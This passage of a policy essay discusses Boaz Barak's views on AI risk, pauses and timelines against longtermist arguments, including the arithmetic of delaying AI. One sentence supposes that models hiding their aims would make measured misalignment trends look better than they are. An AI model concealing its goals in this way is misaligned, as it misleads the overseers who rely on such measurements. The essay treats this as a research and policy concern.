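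By March 2026, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he thought that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He thought the worst news was that governments and other institutions weren't preparing. He doubted that they would make good use of a pause, which he also considered infeasible.

His July essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, is more open to a pause. He calls for research on how to verify one and says that a verified pause "should certainly be one of the policy options we consider". But he still wants restrictions on AI to address "specific measurable risks" rather than hypothetical ones, because broad restrictions could leave the best models in the hands of a few people. It is reasonable to treat research and restrictions differently, because if a risk turns out to be imaginary,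 the research on it has cost some money, while a broad restriction might have concentrated power for years. But a severe risk may become measurable only when it is too late to restrict anything.

The same essay suggests that people could try to measure whether misalignment would grow or shrink if AI systems continuously helped to build their successors. Barak thinks it would do one or the other, because it is very unlikely to stay exactly constant. Growth of 5% a month would more than triple it in two years, while a decline of 5% a month would reduce it by about 70%, so the direction of the trend could matter more than the current level. He admits that treating misalignment as one number is a simplification. Models that hid their aims would also make the trend look better than it was.

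He also doubts that one measure could cover everything. If AI turns out very badly, he guesses the cause will be a "hot mess" of job losses, accidents, distrust and conflict between countries. He therefore recommends work that would help in most scenarios, including technical safety, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and access to strong AI for courts, legislatures and journalists. Hilton's advice to choose robust options leads to a similar list.

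### Whether shorter timelines have narrowed the dispute

Alexander's argument is stronger now than in 2022, when he relied on a forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Barak's 2025 estimate would put AGI-level abilities between 2027 and 2029. A longtermist and a critic who both expect this can agree on most of what to study, such as how to monitor AI agents or stop them from deceiving people. They can also test their methods on models that may be only a few versions away from the dangerous ones, so the sub-goal is closer to the real aim than it would be for a danger in the year 3000.

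But shorter timelines have also made it more urgent to decide how long people should be willing to wait for safer AI. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%. For the 8 billion people alive today, that saves 80 million lives on average. About 600 million people will die during those ten years, and if AI could have saved even a quarter of them, 150 million people will die because of the delay. On these numbers, somebody who counts only present people should reject the delay, but a longtermist should accept it because it also adds a percentage point to the chance that all later generations will exist.

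MacAskill expected this disagreement when he warned that people who fear AI only for their own sake might still want it sooner. Some people oppose a pause for other reasons. Barak's are mostly practical: inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work on more capable models, companies might race to win customers before the pause ended, and the leading companies might keep their lead. A longtermist could share all of these doubts, and someone who counts only present people could support a delay if they thought it would lower the risk by five percentage points instead of one.
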